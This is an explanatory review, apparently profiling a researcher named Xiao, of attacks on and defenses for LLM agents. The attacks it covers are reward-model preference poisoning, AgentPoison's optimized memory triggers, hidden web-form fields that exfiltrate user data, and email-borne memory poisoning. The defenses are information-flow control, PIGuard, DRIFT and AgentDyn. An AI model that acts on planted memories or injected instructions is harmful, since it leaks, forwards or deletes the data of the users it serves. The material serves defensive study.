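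The attack's weak point is the access it requires. The full dataset had about 330,000 comparisons, so 5% is roughly 16,000 labels, and to choose them the attacker must see the whole dataset and have a trained reward model. A single hired annotator could do neither, but an annotation company or the publisher of a free dataset might be able to do both.

Other researchers have looked for defenses. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found poisoned preferences difficult to detect, but weakened the attack by training the reward model and the language model on separate data. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) pointed out that the field still lacked a strong theory of how much poisoned feedback preference-based training can withstand.

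### AgentPoison and planted memories

Many agents consult a store of past tasks or documents before they act. For example, Voyager, a Minecraft agent that Xiao co-authored, saves the code for skills it has learned and looks up relevant ones when it faces a new task.

To find relevant records, an agent uses an encoder E, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. The agent compares a new request q with the stored request k in each record by cosine similarity:

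sim(q, k) = E(q) · E(k) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(k)‖)

The agent copies the records most similar to the current request into the LLM's prompt as examples to follow. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks this lookup. The attacker plants a few records, each showing a harmful action as the response to an ordinary request that contains a trigger phrase. The attack doesn't require retraining the LLM.

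The hard part is getting the agent to retrieve the planted records when the trigger is present, and to ignore them otherwise. Chen and colleagues search for a trigger x that minimizes

L_uni(x) + λ · L_cpt(x)

L_uni is the negative of the average distance between requests containing the trigger and the centers of the clusters that ordinary requests form. Minimizing it moves triggered requests away from everything else in memory. L_cpt is the average distance between triggered requests and their own mean, so minimizing it packs them together. The constant λ balances the two terms.

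Suppose, in a made-up two-dimensional example, that an ordinary record has the embedding (1, 0), a planted record has (0, 1) and a new triggered request has (0.1, 1). The request's similarity to the planted record is about 0.995, and its similarity to the ordinary one is about 0.10. If no ordinary records are near the request, planted ones fill the results.

The search also requires that the planted records make the LLM likely to choose the harmful action and that the trigger read naturally in its sentence. An LLM generates starting phrases. The program then replaces one token at a time, using gradients to shortlist candidates, much as GCG does, and keeps several of the best triggers in each round.

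Chen and colleagues tested AgentPoison on a driving agent, where the attacker's goal was a sudden stop, a question-answering agent, and an agent that manages health records, where the goal was to delete patient data. The success rates here are averages over two LLMs and two types of encoder:

| Agent | Planted records | Share of memory | Retrieved only planted records | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
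| Agent-Driver | 20 of 23,000 | 0.09% | 81.2% | 57.5% |
| ReAct | 4 of 10,000 | 0.04% | 63.8% | 68.5% |
| EHRAgent | 2 of 700 | 0.29% | 98.4% | 61.6% |

The average end-to-end success rate was 62.6%, compared with about 44% for triggers from an adapted version of AutoDAN. The abstract's average of above 80% fits only the retrieval step, and the stated poisoning rate of less than 0.1% doesn't hold for EHRAgent. Chen and colleagues report that normal performance fell by 0.74% on average, with individual results ranging from a loss of 4 points to a gain of more than 3.

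Some of the end-to-end successes may be ordinary mistakes. In one EHRAgent test with Llama 3, the agent chose the attacker's action in only 7.7% of cases where retrieval had worked, yet the end-to-end success rate was 68.9%. With no attack, the same agent got 32.8% of tasks right. The results with GPT-3.5 are easier to interpret. EHRAgent chose the attacker's action more than 90% of the time, and between 54% and 58% of attacks had their full effect.

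Perplexity filtering and rephrasing did little to stop the attack, leaving end-to-end success between 47% and 62% on the two agents tested.

An attacker could plausibly plant records when an agent draws on a source that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. The attacker also needs access to the encoder's internals to optimize the trigger, though triggers often transferred to other encoders, including a closed one from OpenAI. A bigger obstacle is that the trigger has to appear in the request, and an innocent user is unlikely to type an optimized phrase by chance. The attack therefore best suits someone who can both plant records and submit or alter requests.

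### Web pages that collect private data

A web agent reads pages that strangers have written, so an attacker doesn't need access to its memory. In *EIA* (Environmental Injection Attack), Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) consider two attackers, a dishonest web developer and someone who has tampered with a software library that an honest developer uses. Neither knows what the user has asked the agent to do.

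The attacker adds an invisible copy of a form field, with a hidden label that presents it as the place to enter, for example, the user's email address. If the agent types there, a script sends the text to the attacker and removes the field. The agent then continues its task, so the user sees nothing wrong.

Liao and colleagues tested the attack on SeeAct, an agent that first describes the next action from a screenshot, then searches the page's code for the matching field. An invisible field doesn't affect the first stage but can mislead the second. They tested 177 steps involving personal information on saved copies of real websites.

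With GPT-4V as the underlying model, the attack captured the specific piece of personal data in up to 70% of steps, with the highest rate when a copy was placed just above the real field. Averaged over eight positions, each of the three types of injection succeeded in 38% to 45% of steps. Without an attack, the agent completed 78% of steps correctly. A much weaker model leaked data in at most 16% of steps, but it completed only 10% of steps correctly.

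Stealing the user's entire request was harder. Invisible injected text never worked, because the first stage had already determined what the agent would type. When Liao and colleagues made the text faintly visible, the agent leaked the full request in up to 16% of steps.

Liao and colleagues tried three warnings in the system prompt, but these barely changed the rates. They suggest the warnings failed because the injected text resembled the helpful labels on ordinary forms. VirusTotal, a standard malware scanner, flagged none of the altered pages.

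The 70% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because someone who controls a page's code can already steal whatever a visitor types into its forms, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. But only an agent could be tricked into handing over the full request, which might contain a whole travel plan, since a normal visitor never types it into the page.

Xiao also co-authored *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024), which describes a method for generating injected text automatically. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the method as optimization-based, in contrast to attacks that people write by hand.

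### Do such attacks work on current agents?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4V are old by late 2026, but newer agents remain vulnerable. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) tested memory poisoning under much weaker assumptions than AgentPoison's. The attacker only has to place text where the agent will read it once, such as in an email. The agent's own software then saves it to memory, without needing a trigger. For example, an email might falsely state that the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent that stores this "preference" could leak every later invoice, whereas an agent without memory might leak only one.

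Yang and colleagues gave agents sequences of 3 to 35 tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, and injected one text during the first task. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, a plain injected instruction worked immediately in 21–25% of runs. It affected at least one later task in 15–46% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used. When another LLM optimized the text for each memory system, this range rose to 30–71%.

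The choice of memory system mattered mostly after the text was saved. Four of the five systems stored some version of the plain instruction in at least 97% of runs. A-MEM, which searches notes on past sessions, then returned it in 90% of later tasks. Graphiti returned it in only 33%, because it retrieves short facts about how things are related, which can omit the instruction. When the text was returned, the agent acted on it less than a quarter of the time, though optimization raised that to 64% for one system.

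A long history of harmless use offers some protection. When agents started with about 50 earlier conversations in memory, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. It stopped working entirely on one system, Letta, but on another, Memora, it still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs.

The four models Yang and colleagues attacked do not include the strongest of late 2026, and the study did not evaluate defenses designed for memory. However, Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report in which Microsoft's security researchers describe people already manipulating AI memory for profit, a practice the researchers call "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

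## How does Xiao think AI systems should be secured, and do the defenses hold?

Xiao responds to attacks like these by protecting the software around a model as well as the model. On his homepage, he describes his research as working "from both model and system perspectives". A model-level defense is meant to make the model harder to fool, for example by training it to ignore commands in the documents it reads. A system-level defense is built on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, so it limits what a fooled model can do.

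He also wants to automate red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization that made him an AI2050 fellow in 2024, describes his project as developing "red-teaming tools to automatically discover and assess vulnerabilities", along with principled defenses. AutoDAN and AgentPoison are tools of this kind. These statements are brief, and the fuller arguments appear in papers with several co-authors, so some claims in them may not be Xiao's own view.

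### The case for publishing attacks

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, separate two aims that people often confuse. Xiao is one of the paper's 25 authors. Safety, in their terms, means preventing a system from harming the outside world, often by accident. Security means protecting the system from people who want to exploit it. The first usually calls for reducing average harm, and the second for planning against the worst case:

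safety: min over θ of E[L(θ, x)]

security: min over θ of E[max over a of L(θ, a(x))]

Here θ is the model's adjustable settings, x is an input, L measures how badly the model does on it, E is an average over inputs, and a is any change the attacker can make. An attacker who knows how to cause a failure can do so every time, even if it happens by accident only once in a million uses. The aims can also conflict. Adversarial training, for example, makes a classifier more robust under attack but less accurate on ordinary images.

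Qi and colleagues use this distinction to defend research on jailbreaks against critics who point out that a jailbroken chatbot's advice on building a bomb is usually too naive to be dangerous. They reply that a broken safeguard is a security failure whatever the answer contains, and that studying such failures while the harm is moderate prepares people to control more powerful models.

This justifies studying attacks, but publishing them also helps attackers. A program like AutoDAN lets someone with no talent for writing jailbreaks produce them in bulk. The usual answer is that defenders need strong attacks to test against. DiffPure's measured robustness fell sharply once other researchers published better attacks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) add in *AgentDyn* that research on attacking agents lags well behind research on defending them. In their survey of recent papers, 79% of the effort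 went into defenses, almost none of which were ready to deploy.

That answer is convincing when a developer can act on the result, for example by retraining a chatbot it hosts. It is weaker for open models, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. It is also a better argument for publishing a method and its results than for releasing ready-to-run code on the same day.

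### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Suppose a user asks an agent to read emails about company budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The agent's search finds three emails. Two are from coworkers, with budgets of $724 and $1,024. The third is from an outsider and contains an instruction to send all the budgets to the outsider's address. An ordinary agent passes all three emails to the LLM that chooses its next step, so the outsider can change what the agent does.

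Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) use this example in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. They adapt information-flow control, an established computer security technique that tracks where data came from and stops untrusted data from influencing trusted decisions. They split the agent into an LLM planner, which chooses each step, and a conventional program called the executor, which carries it out. A security monitor labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and shows the planner only the trusted data.

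When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the less trusted of their labels:

label(A and B) = label(A) ⊔ label(B)

For example, if the agent merges a hospital's own file with one from an outside database, the merged file is untrusted. An attacker therefore can't hide an instruction by having the agent copy it to a trusted location.

In the budget example, the user's settings mark coworkers as trusted. The planner receives the two real budgets but not the outsider's email, and it plans a message to the manager. The executor can still pass untrusted text to a separate LLM, perhaps to summarize it, but that LLM cannot determine the next step.

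Wu and colleagues prove that this protects the plan. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two collections of data that contain the same trusted items but may differ in everything else. Then, for any plan,

Pr[plan | request, Q₁] = Pr[plan | request, Q₂]

However the outsider rewrites the third email, the probability of each plan stays the same. This theorem covers each request, whereas DiffPure's concerned whole populations of images.

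On InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections, attacks on an ordinary agent running GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 28.7% of the time, or 44.5% with more forceful wording. They never succeeded against Wu and colleagues' system with any of four models. This follows almost directly from the design, since the test labeled every tool's output as untrusted and the planner saw none of it.

The system also seemed to stay useful. With GPT-4 Turbo, it got between 95% and 100% of tasks right on three benchmarks, matching or beating the ordinary agent. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it got 60% right on tasks that needed several tools, compared with 80% for the ordinary agent. But these tasks were different from the InjecAgent ones, so the results don't measure how much an agent can do when everything it reads is untrusted.

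The guarantee covers only the agent's plan. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, an untrusted web page could still make the LLM that summarizes it refuse. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, so an email from a coworker's hijacked account would count as trusted. And if the third email came from a real supplier and contained a budget the planner needed, the monitor would still hide it.

### PIGuard and false alarms

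A detector works earlier, scanning text for injected instructions before the agent reads it. In the budget example, it would scan the search results, and the software could discard them if the detector recognized the attack. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector of this kind. Xiao is the paper's last author, and its first author, Hao Li, also led the work on DRIFT and AgentDyn.

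*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, shows that existing detectors relied too much on certain words. "Ignore" is common in attacks, so a detector might flag a programmer's question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning. Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one to three such words. The open-source detectors they tested let through fewer than 60% of the sentences, and one from Meta let through less than 1%.

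To fix this, Li and Liu trained a small language model on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections. They then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the model from scratch.

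The extra texts raised the detector's accuracy on NotInject from 64.3% to 87.3%. Its detection rate also rose, from 76.0% to 77.4%, so the improvement didn't come from missing more attacks. LlamaGuard3, a larger model, passed 99.7% of the harmless sentences but caught only 28.3% of attacks. Averaged over NotInject, other harmless texts and attacks, the detector scored 83.5%, close to GPT-4o's 85.5%. It took about 15 milliseconds per text, compared with almost 8 seconds for GPT-4o.

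The 30.8% improvement over the best existing model claimed in the abstract is relative (the abstract of the published *PIGuard* gives 30.4%). The gain over ProtectAIv2, the best open-source alternative, was 19.7 percentage points. A detector that misses more than a fifth of known attacks can't be an agent's only protection, since an attacker who sends several emails needs just one to get through.

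### DRIFT and rules that can change

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) returns to controlling the agent's actions, but lets the plan change as the agent works. Xiao is again the last author. It has three parts, each of which uses an LLM.

Before the agent reads any outside data, the Secure Planner lists the functions the agent should need, in order, with a checklist of acceptable values for each. For the budget request, it might list a search for emails followed by a message to the manager's address.

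The Injection Isolator checks the result of every function for instructions that conflict with the user's request, and masks them before they enter the agent's memory. This should remove an outsider's instruction and leave the rest of the result in place. It also covers attacks that change only the agent's final answer, such as an instruction to recommend a certain hotel, which no rule about function calls would catch.

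If the isolator misses the instruction, the agent may try to send the budgets to the outsider. Sending an email is on the list, but the address doesn't match the checklist, so the Dynamic Validator can block the message. The validator also approves functions that aren't on the list if they only read data. If an unlisted function changes data or contacts someone, an LLM judges whether it fits the user's request, and DRIFT asks the user to approve it if it doesn't.

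Li and colleagues tested these parts on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner only | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| All three parts | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

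A fixed plan blocks most attacks but makes the agent about a third less useful. Letting the plan change restores most of the lost usefulness but also lets some attacks through, most of which the isolator then stops. With GPT-4o, a stronger model, DRIFT cut the attack success rate from 51.7% to 1.7%. It used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

DRIFT also did better than CaMeL, a well-known defense that turns the user's request into a fixed program and controls how data flows through it. CaMeL stopped every attack, but its task completion rate under attack was 15.5 percentage points lower than DRIFT's.

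### Tasks that need a change of plan

AgentDojo favors defenses that stick to a plan, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. Its outside data also contains few helpful instructions, so a defense that ignores every instruction in that data loses little performance. Real websites often tell users to log in before they can check out, and an agent has to follow that instruction.

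Li, Wen and colleagues built AgentDyn to test defenses under these conditions. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software management on GitHub and daily life, which they combined with injected instructions to make 560 attack cases. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The average task takes about 7 steps, twice as many as in AgentDojo. These are some of the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections:

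| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

PIGuard's low attack success rate on AgentDyn means little, because the agent can hardly do anything with PIGuard in place, which also makes it hard to hijack. PIGuard was trained not to flag harmless words, but AgentDyn tests whether it also lets harmless instructions through. That is harder, because the same sentence may be legitimate in a website's menu and suspicious in a customer's review, and a detector that judges only the words can't distinguish the two.

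CaMeL's fixed programs couldn't adapt to the tasks. It may also have scored zero because it wasn't properly set up for them. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark, left CaMeL out of its own tests on AgentDyn on the grounds that CaMeL would need extensive policies written for each set of tasks.

DRIFT kept the attack success rate low but completed only about half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Li and colleagues blame its dependence on the initial plan. *AutoDojo* classifies only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks as fully specified by the user. Another 30 leave some parameter open, and 12 leave the action itself open, so a planner that hasn't yet read any outside data often can't know what to allow.

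The test was somewhat harsh on DRIFT, because Li and colleagues told agents to finish tasks without asking for confirmation. In their evaluations of DRIFT, a request for the user's approval counts as a refusal. A real user could have approved some of the steps DRIFT asked about, though frequent requests would defeat the purpose of an agent.

Meta SecAlign, a model-level defense, had the best balance of security and usefulness, which counts against the view that system-level defenses can replace better models. About one attack in eleven still succeeded against Meta SecAlign.

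All these attacks used one standard template, and Li and colleagues concede that such attacks are weak against the latest models. They mainly wanted to measure usefulness. AgentDyn is therefore good evidence that these defenses interfere with ordinary work, but it isn't a demanding test of their security.

### Giving up the complete guarantee

In the position paper *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., March 2026), Xiao and seven co-authors argue that a general-purpose agent must be able to revise both its plan and its security rules. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a bill that arrived by email. A rule that the payee must come from the user's own message would block the payment. But if the agent can take the payee from the email, an attacker's email might change who gets the money.

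Fixed rules can't settle every such case, so Xiang and colleagues accept that an LLM must make some security decisions. To make it harder to fool, they would show it only a structured summary, such as the proposed change to the plan, and never the raw email. Other decisions need the user, because no model can determine which emails a particular person considers "urgent".

In one of their proposals, the agent's model restates every instruction it intends to follow, and ordinary software traces each one to its source by matching the text. In the budget example, the instruction to send the budgets away would match the outsider's email, and the system could block it or ask the user. This works only if the model restates its instructions faithfully. Xiang and colleagues think it would be easier to teach a model to do this than to ignore all malicious text, but they report no experiment to support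 that.

Xiang and colleagues agree that relying on a model for security decisions rules out a "100% formal security guarantee". They note that human assistants also fall for phishing emails, and say the realistic aim is to stop easy attacks and make the rest difficult. This is a clear retreat from the theorem that Xiao published with Wu and Cecchetti, and it is hard to reconcile with the "provable guarantee" on his homepage. Both positions can hold if the guarantee is for agents with narrow, predictable jobs, which Xiang and colleagues leave out of their discussion.

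They argue that a system-level design is still valuable without the guarantee, because it narrows what the model has to judge. Training a model to assess one proposed change in a fixed format should be easier than training it to withstand any text an attacker can write.

### Attackers who adapt

Li and colleagues, who designed DRIFT, published one adaptive test of its security. They attacked the isolator with handwritten injected text and with PAIR, a method in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites an attack. The attack success rate rose from 1.35% to 2.05% with the handwritten text and to 1.97% with PAIR. But they treated the isolator as the only part an attacker could target. Xiang and colleagues write that adaptive attackers may still be able to steer a DRIFT agent and mislead the model that judges its actions.

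They similarly criticize the whole field because nearly all benchmarks use fixed attacks, usually with a goal quite unlike the user's task, such as posting misinformation when the user wanted a summary. A real attacker might change only the amount of a payment the user had asked for. Xiang and colleagues also cite evidence that attacks optimized against a particular defense can be substantially more effective than fixed ones. They cite a paper by Milad Nasr and colleagues subtitled "Stronger adaptive attacks bypass defenses against LLM jailbreaks and prompt injections", and *PISmith* (2026), by Chenlong Yin and colleagues, who use reinforcement learning to train an attacker LLM and include PIGuard among their seven targets.

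PIGuard's 77% detection rate was measured on fixed collections of attacks, so it probably overstates how well the detector would do against someone who can study it. Designing a new attack for every defense takes a lot of work. As an easier minimum, Xiang and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should let its attacker LLM read a description of the defense it is trying to beat.
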